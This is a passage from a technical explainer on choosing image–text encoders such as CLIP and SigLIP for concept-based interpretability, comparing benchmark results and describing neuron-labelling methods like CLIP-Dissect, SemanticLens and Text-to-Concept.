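| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 512 | 224 | 32 | 400 million | 63.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 512 | 224 | 16 | 400 million | 68.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 768 | 224 | 14 | 400 million | 75.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 768 | 336 | 14 | 400 million | 76.2% |
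| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 512 | 224 | 32 | 2 billion | 66.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 632 million | 1,024 | 224 | 14 | 2 billion | 78.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 768 | 224 | 16 | WebLI, English | 76.2% |
| SigLIP So400m/14 | 400 million | 1,152 | 384 | 14 | WebLI, English | 83.2% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 768 | 256 | 32 | WebLI | 74.0% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 768 | 256 | 16 | WebLI | 79.1% |
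| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 303 million | 1,024 | 256 | 16 | WebLI | 82.5% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m/16 | 400 million | 1,152 | 256 | 16 | WebLI | 83.4% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m/16 | 400 million | 1,152 | 512 | 16 | WebLI | 84.3% |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 1 billion | 1,536 | 256 | 16 | WebLI | 84.5% |
| Perception Encoder B/16 | 90 million | 1,024 | 224 | 16 | 5.4 billion | 78.4% |
| Perception Encoder G/14 | 1.9 billion | 1,280 | 448 | 14 | 5.4 billion | 85.4% |
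| MobileCLIP-S2 | 36 million | 512 | 256 | none | 1.3 billion | 74.4% |

ViT stands for vision transformer. The letter after it gives the size (base, large, huge or giant), and the last number is the width of a patch in pixels. So400m is a model shape that Google's researchers optimised for about 400 million parameters. WebLI is Google's collection of 10 billion images with accompanying text, and the first SigLIP used only the English texts.

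Parameter count is a poor guide to ImageNet accuracy across model families. MobileCLIP-S2 scores 11 points higher than CLIP ViT-B/32 with less than half as many parameters. SigLIP 2's ViT-B/16 scores higher than OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which is seven times as large. Newer models have had better data and training, which have mattered more than size on this benchmark.

### What size, patch width and resolution change

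A vision transformer scales the image to a fixed resolution, cuts it into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers pass information between the patches, and a final step combines the vectors into one embedding. A larger model has more or wider layers, so it can learn more visual distinctions. Patch size and image resolution determine how much detail the layers receive. A 224×224 image gives 49 patches of 32×32 pixels or 196 patches of 16×16, and a 512×512 image gives 1,024 patches of 16×16.

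Suppose the black tip of a fox's tail is 100 pixels wide in a square photograph 1,600 pixels across. At a resolution of 224 it shrinks to 14 pixels, less than half the width of a 32-pixel patch, so its colour reaches the model mixed with that of the surrounding sand. At 512 it is 32 pixels wide and can fill four 16-pixel patches. A larger model can't recover detail that scaling has removed, but cropping the photograph first to an area 400 pixels across would leave the tip 56 pixels wide even at a resolution of 224.

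For ImageNet, the table lets us look at the three effects one at a time:

- **Patch width.** Going from 32 to 16 pixels adds 5.4 points to CLIP's base model and 5.1 to SigLIP 2's, with almost no change in parameters.
- **Resolution.** Going from 256 to 512 pixels adds 0.9 points to SigLIP 2 So400m/16.
- **Size.** At 256 pixels with patches of 16, SigLIP 2 rises from 79.1% for the base model to 82.5%, 83.4% and 84.5% for the larger ones.

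Even the SigLIP 2 models differ from one another in more than size. The base models had extra training guided by a larger model, and the giant image encoder is paired with a So400m-sized text encoder.

These gains are in matching the names of whole objects, which CLIP and SigLIP already do best. Matching a small part, such as a tail tip, probably depends more on patch width and resolution. Higher resolution helps little with a phrase like "left of the tree" if the text encoder doesn't preserve that relation.

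A user can make only as many concept vectors perpendicular to one another as the embedding has numbers, so 600 phrases are too many for that correction in CLIP ViT-B/16 but not in SigLIP So400m. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, also consider CLIP's embedding length of 512 one reason their explanations can't predict every concept accurately.

Larger models and finer patches take more computing time. The computation per picture is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of patches, so SigLIP So400m/14 at 384 pixels needs about 70 times as much as CLIP ViT-B/32. Differences can be much smaller in practice. When Tokas and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model on 162,770 photographs of faces, encoding took 845 seconds with SigLIP and 517 seconds with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the same graphics card. A user has to encode each collection only once.

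### Comparisons within one family

A direct test of how model size affects the matching of concept names would compare two sizes of one family on the same labelled concepts, with the same patch width and resolution. The available evidence is less direct. In the SigLIP models that Bangachev and colleagues examined, the distance between the 95% marks for true and false labels grew from 0.020 for the base model to 0.025 for the large one and 0.028 for So400m. But the resolution also rose from 224 to 256 to 384 pixels, and the labels were ImageNet classes, not parts or colours. For CLIP, the study of word co-occurrence described earlier found that larger models did little better on objects in unusual combinations.

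OpenAI also released CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, vision transformers and convolutional networks, trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models* (Schiappa, Claypoole and colleagues, 2023) compared how well the two kinds recognise attributes. Each test used two MS COCO photographs of the same kind of object with opposite attributes, such as a small dog and a large dog, and checked whether the model chose the right photograph for each phrase. The convolutional versions did better on materials, patterns and textures, and the transformers on colours and shapes.

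The comparison averages over versions of different sizes, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. It still gives someone using many texture words a reason to include a convolutional CLIP in a trial, even though its ImageNet accuracy may be lower.

Schiappa and colleagues found that materials and patterns were easier than colours for all the models they tested, whereas colour was easiest in most of the tests described earlier. Their test gives each attribute only one alternative, an opposite that the researchers chose by hand, so the difficulty of each category depends heavily on how different those opposites look.

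Another experiment in the same paper keeps the model size fixed and changes the training. The researchers trained CLIP ViT-B/32 further on captions with a swapped attribute or relation, then blended the new weights with the old ones. They did this for the text encoder alone, the image encoder alone, and both. RelComp, their test of attributes and relations, has a chance score of 25%. In Probe-R, the model chooses between the true caption and one with an implausible subject or relation, so the chance score is 50%.

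| Model | ImageNet | RelComp | Probe-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.6% | 51.9% | 53.5% |
| Text encoder retrained | 57.9% | 67.9% | 71.1% |
| Image encoder retrained | 61.5% | 54.7% | 61.4% |
| Both retrained | 54.6% | 64.3% | 71.2% |

Retraining only the text encoder raised the relation score by almost 18 points, though some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question. The image embeddings didn't change, so they already held information about relations that the original text vectors didn't use. The same retraining lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly six points. Since the two scores can move in opposite directions, ImageNet accuracy is a poor basis for choosing an encoder when the user's vocabulary contains relations.

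### SigLIP and CLIP on faces and everyday scenes

Comparisons between families are more common, but they change the data, the loss, the resolution and often the model size at once. If SigLIP does better, the sigmoid loss may not be the reason. Zhai and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well with large batches, so the data and the rest of the training are more likely causes.

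Tokas and colleagues made the widest comparison of encoders, running their method with SigLIP, CLIP, OpenCLIP-H and Perception Encoder. The score is again the rank correlation between the effects measured by hiding concepts and the reference values from separately marked regions. The target was a ResNet-18 classifier, with 26 concepts for faces and 103 for everyday scenes. They tested each encoder with and without the two corrections described earlier (subtracting the text mean and making the concept vectors perpendicular).

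| Faces | No correction | Text mean only | Perpendicular only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.613 | **0.615** |
| CLIP | **0.409** | 0.371 | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 0.186 | 0.349 | 0.322 | **0.354** |
| Perception Encoder | 0.544 | **0.573** | 0.544 | 0.498 |

| Everyday scenes | No correction | Text mean only | Perpendicular only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.274 | 0.300 | **0.318** | 0.315 |
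| CLIP | 0.272 | **0.331** | 0.309 | 0.322 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 0.156 | **0.197** | 0.172 | 0.180 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.192 | **0.245** | 0.226 | 0.223 |

With each encoder at its best setting, SigLIP is far ahead of CLIP on faces, and CLIP is slightly ahead on scenes. (A summary table in the paper gives SigLIP 0.633 on faces, but the best value in the full grid is 0.615.) OpenCLIP-H scores lowest on both, although it is larger than any CLIP model that OpenAI released, so a larger encoder evidently doesn't guarantee better explanations. Its size may not be the cause of its low scores, because it was also trained on different data.

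The ranking of the four encoders depends on whether the text mean is subtracted and whether the vectors are made perpendicular. On faces, Perception Encoder leads with neither correction. With both, CLIP falls to last, because making the vectors perpendicular lowers its score by about 0.15 and raises SigLIP's by about 0.09. A comparison that applied the same corrections to all four would therefore partly measure which encoder those corrections suit. On scenes, subtracting the text mean alone raises every encoder's score by 0.03 to 0.06.

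Each face task has only 26 concepts, so a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2, or about 0.14 after averaging over the two tasks. Comparisons between encoders are somewhat more precise because all were tested on the same concepts, but SigLIP's lead of 0.04 over Perception Encoder could easily be chance. Its lead of 0.21 over CLIP is more convincing, especially because a second method also favored SigLIP. When Tokas and colleagues instead trained a concept bottleneck model to imitate each of three classifiers, the version built on SigLIP scored 0.20 to 0.29 on faces and the version built on CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 0.14 to 0.20. The two versions did equally well on scenes.

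Their main method also requires an encoder to match a phrase to individual patches, not just to a whole picture, because it uses those matches to decide what to hide. CLIP's and SigLIP's losses apply to the whole-picture embedding and don't directly train the patches to match text. An encoder could therefore rank whole pictures well but perform poorly with this method, which may partly explain OpenCLIP-H's poor results.

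### Swapping only the encoder

Two other papers replace CLIP with SigLIP and change nothing else in the method. In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) build a concept bottleneck model that learns new classes in several phases without keeping the old pictures. The encoder's matching scores are the training targets for the concept units, so better scores should give units that correspond more closely to their names. To check this, the researchers compare each unit's activity over the test pictures with the matching scores of every concept in the list, and count how often the intended concept is among the five closest.

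| Dataset | Phases | Accuracy, CLIP | Accuracy, SigLIP | Top five, CLIP | Top five, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.6% | 68.8% | 73.6% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 68.7% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 67.2% | 67.8% | 49.4% | 71.8% |
| CUB | 4 | 60.5% | 62.2% | 72.9% | 78.9% |
| CUB | 10 | 62.4% | 65.3% | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| CUB | 20 | 63.6% | 66.1% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
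| TinyImageNet | 5 | 47.0% | 48.6% | 66.6% | 74.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 47.2% | 48.7% | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 47.3% | 48.5% | 57.0% | 66.5% |

SigLIP has higher class accuracy in every row, by 0.1 to 2.9 points, with the largest gains on the bird species of CUB. The differences in the last two columns are larger, and SigLIP leads there in eight of the nine rows. The 20-phase rows may be less reliable, because the paper gives two values, 0.837 and 0.890, for a related measure of SigLIP on CIFAR-100 in what should be the same run.

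Javadi and colleagues use CLIP's matching scores as the standard for the check. This should favour the units trained on CLIP, which makes SigLIP's lead more notable. But the last two columns measure agreement between models, and a unit can agree with CLIP about "tail" when both respond to the animal instead. Finding out whether SigLIP's units are more often right would require labelled pictures.

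Another experiment in the paper shows that class accuracy can reveal little about an encoder. The researchers added random noise to the matching scores during training, at levels up to the strength of the scores themselves. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.6% to 47.4% on TinyImageNet. The noise lowered accuracy about as much as using CLIP in place of SigLIP did. A classifier can combine many poor scores into a good prediction, but a person reading an explanation usually sees only the top few.

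Kuroki and Yamasaki use pictures in which people have outlined the concepts. They train a small network to turn a ResNet-50 classifier's features into the encoder's image embedding, then use gradients to map where in the picture each concept is. The pictures come from Broden, a collection of about 63,000 images with outlined objects, parts, colours and materials. To score a map, they vary the cut-off that separates the concept from the background, plot the overlap with the true outline, and take the area under the curve (AUC). Large regions get a high area even from a random map, so they rescale it:

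$$\text{NRA} = \frac{\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

This normalised region accuracy (NRA) is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one, and a map that scores above 0.5 counts as a hit. Replacing CLIP ViT-B/16 with SigLIP raised the average NRA from 0.361 to 0.388 and the hit rate from 24.7% to 29.5%. The hit rate rose more, from 20.9% to 28.3%, when the network had trained without any concept names. SigLIP's advantage therefore extends to concepts that the user doesn't list before training.

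More than 70% of the concept regions are still misses with SigLIP, even though the score uses the best of four candidate maps for each concept, chosen using the true outline. The paper reports SigLIP's result only as an average over the four types of concept, so it is unclear whether SigLIP improved on CLIP's hit rate for parts (18.5%) or only for objects (43.6%).

### Does the encoder or the vision model matter more?

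*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) varies both the backbone, which is the vision model whose features the classifier uses, and the image–text model that scores the concepts during training. It combines four of each on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. DINOv2 and Franca are vision models trained on images alone, and SAIL and FLAIR are two newer image–text models. The first column of results gives the accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone, with no concepts.

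| Backbone | No concepts | CLIP | SigLIP | SAIL | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 89.16% | 90.12% | 85.56% | 87.00% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 91.74% | 89.28% | 89.68% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.66% | 93.68% | 88.40% | 90.08% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 95.84% | 96.14% | 93.56% | 93.84% |

SigLIP has the highest accuracy of the four image–text models in three of the four rows, but its average lead over CLIP is only 0.2 points. With Franca, the lead is 0.02 points, or one photograph if the test set has the usual 5,000. On CIFAR-100, CUB and Places365, the best combination used CLIP.

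The choice of backbone makes a larger difference than the choice of image–text model. Moving from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder adds 6.0 to 8.0 points, while the best and worst image–text models in a row differ by 2.6 to 5.3. Most of the backbone's effect has little to do with concepts, because the plain linear classifier also improves by 5.3 points. Someone building a new classifier can choose a better backbone, but someone explaining an existing target model can't change it, so only the differences along each row matter to them.

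These figures measure how often the predicted class is right, not whether the concept names are accurate. Tapli and colleagues found that some concept bottleneck models keep high accuracy when random strings replace the concepts. Their own design is more sensitive to the concept list, but its final layer also learns from the output of the plain linear classifier, which may hide some differences between encoders.

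They also propose a measure computed directly from the concept scores. For each picture, they take the 100 highest standardised scores, turn them into shares with a softmax and compute the entropy, which is 4.61 if all 100 shares are equal and lower if a few concepts dominate. A suitable vocabulary should give lower entropy than an absurd one, such as terms from Roman law. With SigLIP it did on all three datasets, although the difference on ImageNet100 was small (4.494 against 4.534). With CLIP, the two vocabularies were almost equal on ImageNet100, and the legal terms gave slightly lower entropy than the relevant concepts on CUB and Places365.

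SAIL separated the two vocabularies much more clearly on ImageNet100 (3.660 against 4.504), but had the lowest accuracy in every row of the grid. Entropy depends on how concentrated the scores are, and a model can concentrate them on the wrong concepts. The measure is therefore suitable only for comparing vocabularies within one encoder, not for choosing between encoders.

### When a small encoder may be enough

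A large encoder is not always necessary. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, search for the neurons in a vision model that respond to a given phrase. They had ViT-B/32 models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP available, but chose MobileCLIP-S2 as the default for ImageNet. With it, searches for "dog snout", "cat snout" and the more general "animal snout" returned suitably different neurons. These selected examples show that the small model can handle fairly specific phrases, but neither they nor its use as the default shows that it is as good as So400m.

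Their method probably makes the encoder's task easier. It crops each picture to the region that activates the neuron, which enlarges small parts, and then averages the embeddings of many such crops, which reduces the influence of any one background. A user who scores single, uncropped photographs has neither advantage and may need smaller patches or a higher resolution.

The subject of the images can matter more than the encoder's family or size. For photographs of skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues switched to WhyLesionCLIP, a model specialised for such images. General web captions seldom describe a lesion's border or pigment in a dermatologist's terms, and using a larger encoder doesn't add such descriptions to the training data.

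### Testing two sizes on one's own concepts

The swaps by Javadi and colleagues and by Kuroki and Yamasaki don't compare two sizes of one family, and neither do the grids by Tapli and colleagues and by Tokas and colleagues. A user who wants to know whether a larger SigLIP names tails better has to measure it on a few hundred labelled pictures.

SigLIP 2 suits such a test because its base, large and So400m models all come in a version with 16-pixel patches and 256-pixel resolution. Adding CLIP ViT-B/16 allows a comparison between families. For each concept, the user collects pictures that show it and pictures that don't. When the concept is a part, the precautions from the earlier test of part names apply. Every model then scores the same pictures with the same prompts.

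To compare the models, the user can calculate ranking accuracy, the measure that Kazmierczak and colleagues applied to single pictures, for which chance is 0.5:

$$A_c = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}\sum_{i\in +}\ \sum_{j\in -}\mathbf{1}\big[s_c(i) > s_c(j)\big]$$

Here $s_c(i)$ is the matching score of picture $i$ for concept $c$, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of pictures with and without the concept. The measure needs no threshold and isn't affected if one encoder's scores run higher than another's. But subtracting the text mean can change the result, so the user should test each encoder with and without it, choose the better setting on half of the pictures and report the accuracy on the other half.

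Suppose the test is about photographs of foxes, and the half kept for reporting has 50 pictures with each concept and 50 without. These results are invented:

| Concept | SigLIP 2 base | SigLIP 2 large | SigLIP 2 So400m | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| fence | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| pale fur | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| tail | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
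| black-tipped tail | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

For "snow", the base model ranks a snowy picture above a snowless one 97 times out of 100, so a larger model can improve very little. For "fence" and "pale fur", a larger model raises ranking accuracy by a few hundredths at most. With 50 pictures in each group, a ranking accuracy near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so those improvements could be chance.

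Size seems to matter only in the "Tail" row. The rise from 0.58 to 0.70 accounts for more than half of So400m's lead over the base model in the average, so a user without part names in the vocabulary would have little reason to choose the larger model. Before relying on the rise, the user should repeat the row with 200 pictures in each group, which halves the standard error. The user can also draw many random samples from the pictures, with repeats allowed, and calculate the difference between the two models in each. If So400m is ahead in nearly all of them, the improvement is probably real.

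CLIP does worse than the SigLIP 2 base model in four of the five rows. The two have nearly the same number of parameters and the same patch width, but their data, training and resolution differ, so the table can't show which of these differences causes the gap.

No model does much better than chance on "black-tipped tail", and going from 86 million to 400 million parameters makes no difference. The next thing to try is a more detailed image, either with the 512-pixel version of So400m or with crops around the tail. If accuracy still stays near 0.5, the phrase should come off the list.

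## Explaining another vision model through the shared space

A classifier trained only on labelled photographs has no text encoder, and its features lie in a different space from CLIP's, so researchers cannot compare them directly with a phrase such as "large ears". They can use photographs to connect the two models, because both accept photographs as input. They then either label the classifier's neurons one at a time or translate its whole feature vector into CLIP's space.

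### Labelling neurons with CLIP-Dissect

A neuron here means one output of a layer. In a convolutional network it is a channel, which produces a map of activations over the picture. Oikarinen and Weng average that map into a single number, and CLIP-Dissect then takes three steps:

1. Embed the probe images and the concept vocabulary with CLIP, and fill a table with the cosine of every image and every concept.
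2. Run the same images through the target model and record the neuron's activation on each.
3. Choose the concept whose column in the table best follows the neuron's activations.

A user can change the vocabulary by editing a text file. It is harder to choose a measure of how closely a column follows the neuron's activations. Cosine similarity works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng compared measures on the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron's correct label is its class name. With ImageNet's validation photographs as probe images, cosine similarity gave the correct name for 15.9% of the neurons, while their own measure, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), gave it for 95.0%.

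SoftWPMI first turns each image's row of cosines into probabilities $p(c\mid x_i)$ with a softmax over the vocabulary. Let $\pi_{ik}$ be the probability that image $i$ shows whatever neuron $k$ responds to, and let the layer have $K$ neurons. Then

$$E_k(c)=\prod_i\big(1-\pi_{ik}+\pi_{ik}\,p(c\mid x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{SoftWPMI}(c,k)=\log E_k(c)-\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}E_j(c)\Big)$$

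An image with $\pi_{ik}=0$ has no effect on the product, while an image with $\pi_{ik}=1$ multiplies it by $p(c\mid x_i)$. $E_k(c)$ is therefore high only if the concept suits all of the neuron's main images. The second term subtracts the concept's average score across the layer, so a word that suits every neuron gains nothing. This is the same comparison as in the PMI of a picture and a caption, with a neuron's images in place of the single picture. Oikarinen and Weng set $\lambda$ to 1 and multiplied the cosines by 10 before the softmax. They lowered $\pi_{ik}$ from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for all others.

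This example illustrates the calculation with four photographs, three concepts and a layer of two neurons. Neuron A responds most to the fox and then the rabbit, and neuron B responds most to the camel and then the horse. Each cell gives an invented cosine and the probability computed from it.

| Photo | "large ears" | "animal" | "hooves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.14 → 0.12 |
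| rabbit | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.47 | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| camel | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.28 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.37 |
| horse | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.28 → 0.46 | 0.27 → 0.42 |

Let $\pi$ be 0.998 for each neuron's top photograph, 0.97 for its second and 0 for the other two. For neuron A and "large ears", the fox's factor is 0.398 and the rabbit's is 0.447, so their product is 0.178.

| | "large ears" | "animal" | "hooves" |
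|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ for neuron A | 0.178 | 0.238 | 0.015 |
| $E$ for neuron B | 0.018 | 0.242 | 0.164 |
| Average | 0.098 | 0.240 | 0.089 |
| SoftWPMI for neuron A | 0.60 | −0.01 | −1.79 |

Without the second term, neuron A's label would be "animal", which has the highest cosine with both the fox and the rabbit. But "animal" fits neuron B just as well, so the second term lowers its score to about zero, and "large ears" becomes neuron A's label.

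Because the measure compares images with one another, it can assign a neuron a concept that no probe image shows. Oikarinen and Weng labelled an ImageNet classifier's neurons using CIFAR-100, a set of small images with no birds or dogs. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct species to 22 of 59 bird neurons and the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog neurons. Pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs were enough to identify two heron neurons. But most of these labels were wrong, so it is much safer to use probe images that contain the likely concepts.

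Averaging the activation map discards information about where in the picture the neuron responded, which causes errors with simple patterns. In the first layer of one network, CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron "zebra" when it probably detected stripes. It labelled another "underwater" when it probably detected blue, a mistake that human annotators also made. For a third neuron, which responded to white backgrounds, it missed the background. If most of the striped probe images show zebras, nothing in the calculation favours "stripes" over "zebra". Adding striped shirts and awnings to the probe images should help.

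### From a neuron's top images to a vector

SemanticLens, the method that Dreyer and colleagues use to search for neurons by phrase, keeps some of the spatial information, because it crops a neuron's top images (those that activate it most) before averaging their embeddings:

$$\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad s_k(c)=\cos(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k,\mathbf{v}_c)-\cos(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k,\mathbf{v}_\varnothing)$$

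Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th crop, and $\mathbf{v}_\varnothing$ is the embedding of a prompt template with no concept filled in. On ImageNet, about 30 crops were enough for the average to stabilise. For a given neuron, the subtracted term is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase fits that neuron best, though it can change which neuron best fits a given phrase. It also provides a natural cut-off, because a neuron stays unlabelled if no phrase scores above zero.

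SemanticLens represents each neuron as a vector, rather than labelling it with a word as CLIP-Dissect does. A user can compare that vector with a new phrase, a photograph or a neuron from another network without running the target model again. SemanticLens also computes how much each neuron contributed to a prediction. For the ImageNet class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues found relevant neurons for curved horns, as expected, but also for carts and palm trees. Some relevant neurons matched no phrase in the vocabulary, but the images that activated them most showed that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in the ox photographs.

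They then checked whether such surroundings affect the classifier, using generated pictures without an ox. Pictures with only one cue (a cart, a palm tree or an Indian person) scored lower for "ox" than a real ox photograph more than 98% of the time. Pictures that combined all three scored lower 91% of the time, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five classes for over half of them. The weakness suggested by the labels was therefore real, but it mattered mainly when several cues appeared together.

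A second case shows that a set of labelled neurons may not include everything the model has learned about a concept. Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found neurons for red skin, rulers and plasters, none of which should influence a diagnosis. After they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, adding a red tint to test pictures still reduced accuracy on the non-melanoma cases by more than 20%. Other neurons presumably carried the same information under different labels or no label. Retraining on pictures with artificially added rulers, plasters and redness reduced the network's sensitivity to these features much more than removing neurons did.

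### Subtracting look-alikes

Averaging top images works badly when something irrelevant appears in nearly all of them. If a neuron responds to cartons and most of the cartons contain a cat, the average will match "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) pairs each top image with the probe image that has the highest CLIP similarity to it among those that activate the neuron less than average. A cat in a carton might be paired with a cat on a sofa.

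With $\mathbf{x}^{+}$ for the top image's embedding and $\mathbf{x}^{-}$ for the look-alike's, the method removes their shared content:

$$\mathbf{u}=\mathbf{x}^{+}-\gamma\,(\mathbf{x}^{+}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{-})\,\mathbf{x}^{-}$$

It adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly, and picks the phrase that best matches the sum. Suppose the first coordinate stands for cartons and the second for cats. The cat in the carton has the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$, so it matches "cat" better than "carton". The look-alike has the embedding $(0, 1)$. The result is $(0.6, 0)$ with $\gamma=1$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ with $\gamma=0.5$, and both match "carton" better than "cat".

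Real embeddings also share a large component unrelated to what any particular picture shows, and the subtraction removes much of that too. Subtracting the image mean may therefore give part of the same benefit.

In one real case, nearly all of a neuron's top images showed spiders. Methods that used only the top images chose "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures generated from those labels hardly activated the neuron. The look-alikes showed spiders and insects without webs, and after the subtraction the label became "spider web". Bouanani and colleagues tested labels for 200 ResNet-50 neurons by generating pictures from them and measuring each neuron's response. The average response was 34% of the neuron's maximum with full subtraction, 31% with CLIP-Dissect and 28% with SemanticLens.

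The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a neuron that responded to elephants, the look-alikes showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what the elephant had in common with other animals, and the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

Full subtraction also did badly on photographs of skin lesions, where the two sets of images had an average cosine of 0.96. When two unit vectors are that similar, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 long, and much of it may be noise. When the vocabulary contained only the eight diagnoses in the dataset, the labels from full subtraction followed the neurons' activity less closely than those from any other method. When labels from a language model were added to the vocabulary, full subtraction did better than two of the other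 methods but still worse than subtraction with $\gamma=0.5$. A user should therefore check how similar the pairs are before choosing $\gamma$.

Look-alikes can also improve the vocabulary. For each neuron, Bouanani and colleagues showed nine top images to a language model that accepts image input and asked it for three labels. This produced an average of 390 different labels for 200 neurons. When they also showed the model the nine look-alikes and asked what only the top images had in common, the number rose to 529. These labels also tended to follow the neurons' activity more closely.

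### Translating the whole feature vector

A prediction usually depends on many neurons, so a list of their labels can be long and hard to interpret. Moayeri and colleagues instead translate the target model's whole feature vector into CLIP's space. Their method, Text-to-Concept, runs a set of images through both models and fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}$ that predict one model's output from the other's:

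$$\min_{W,\mathbf{b}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert W^{\top}h(I_i)+\mathbf{b}-f(I_i)\big\rVert^{2}$$

Here $h$ is the target model up to its final features and $f$ is CLIP's image encoder. The images need no captions or labels, and a fifth of ImageNet's training set was roughly enough. Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map because it can only mix and shift the features it receives, while a more flexible map might change the meaning of the features.

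After the fit, the user translates a photograph's features $\mathbf{z}=h(I)$ and compares the result with any concept vector. The comparison can also take place in the target model's own space, because

$$(W^{\top}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{v}_c=\mathbf{z}\cdot(W\mathbf{v}_c)+\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}_c$$

The vector $W\mathbf{v}_c$ is a direction in the target model's feature space, so an analyst could use it like a concept activation vector without collecting example pictures.

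Moayeri and colleagues tested the translation by using it for zero-shot classification. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy at sorting photographs into 17 broad categories. On handwritten digits, most models did little better than chance, probably because a model can do well on ImageNet without learning the shapes of digits. Most models named colours better than CLIP, but this test used only one plain patch for each of 11 colours, so one mistake changes the accuracy by nine percentage points.

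They also scored 28 attributes on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as trucks, ships and cats. The average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Parts had the highest AUCs, some close to 1, and colours had the lowest. Most of the evidence on CLIP shows the reverse, and the choice of classes probably explains the difference. If nearly every truck has wheels and no cat does, a model can score "wheels" well just by recognising trucks. Ruling this out would require a same-class comparison like the earlier one for "tail".

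The translation also works for vectors that don't come from a picture. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and Moayeri and colleagues translated these into CLIP's space. They then used ZeroCap, a system in which a CLIP embedding guides the language model GPT-2, and had GPT-2 write one word for each translated vector. For each of the three classifiers tested, people who saw photographs of the class judged between 92% and 95% of the words relevant. Relevance is a lenient standard, since "dog" is relevant to every breed of dog, but the result suggests that the translation preserves the general meaning of a class.

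### Why the map works better towards CLIP

Moayeri and colleagues also fitted maps from CLIP to other models, and these preserved less of the other model's accuracy. The main reason is probably that CLIP has fewer features. CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512 and a ResNet-50 has 2,048, so a map from CLIP to the ResNet has to predict 2,048 numbers from 512. An affine map can't add dimensions, so its outputs span at most 512 of the 2,048, and it loses any variation in the remaining 1,536.

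The direction of translation also matters for text. Moayeri and colleagues found that translating the concept vector into the target model's space and comparing it with the original features worked less well. The difference in dimensions may be one cause, and the modality gap may be another, because the map is trained only on image embeddings.

If the number of features is the reason, translation towards CLIP should be harder for a target model with fewer features than CLIP. Some small vision transformers have only 384, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest this is why another method of fitting the map helped transformers more than ResNets. In that method, they trained the map to classify labelled ImageNet photographs by comparing them with CLIP's text vectors. Across two ResNets and two transformers, this raised zero-shot accuracy by 5 percentage points on tasks similar to ImageNet and lowered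 it by 11 points on unrelated ones. A map trained on class names can ignore everything that doesn't help separate the classes, so the original method is better for a broad vocabulary.

### Translating only what drove the decision

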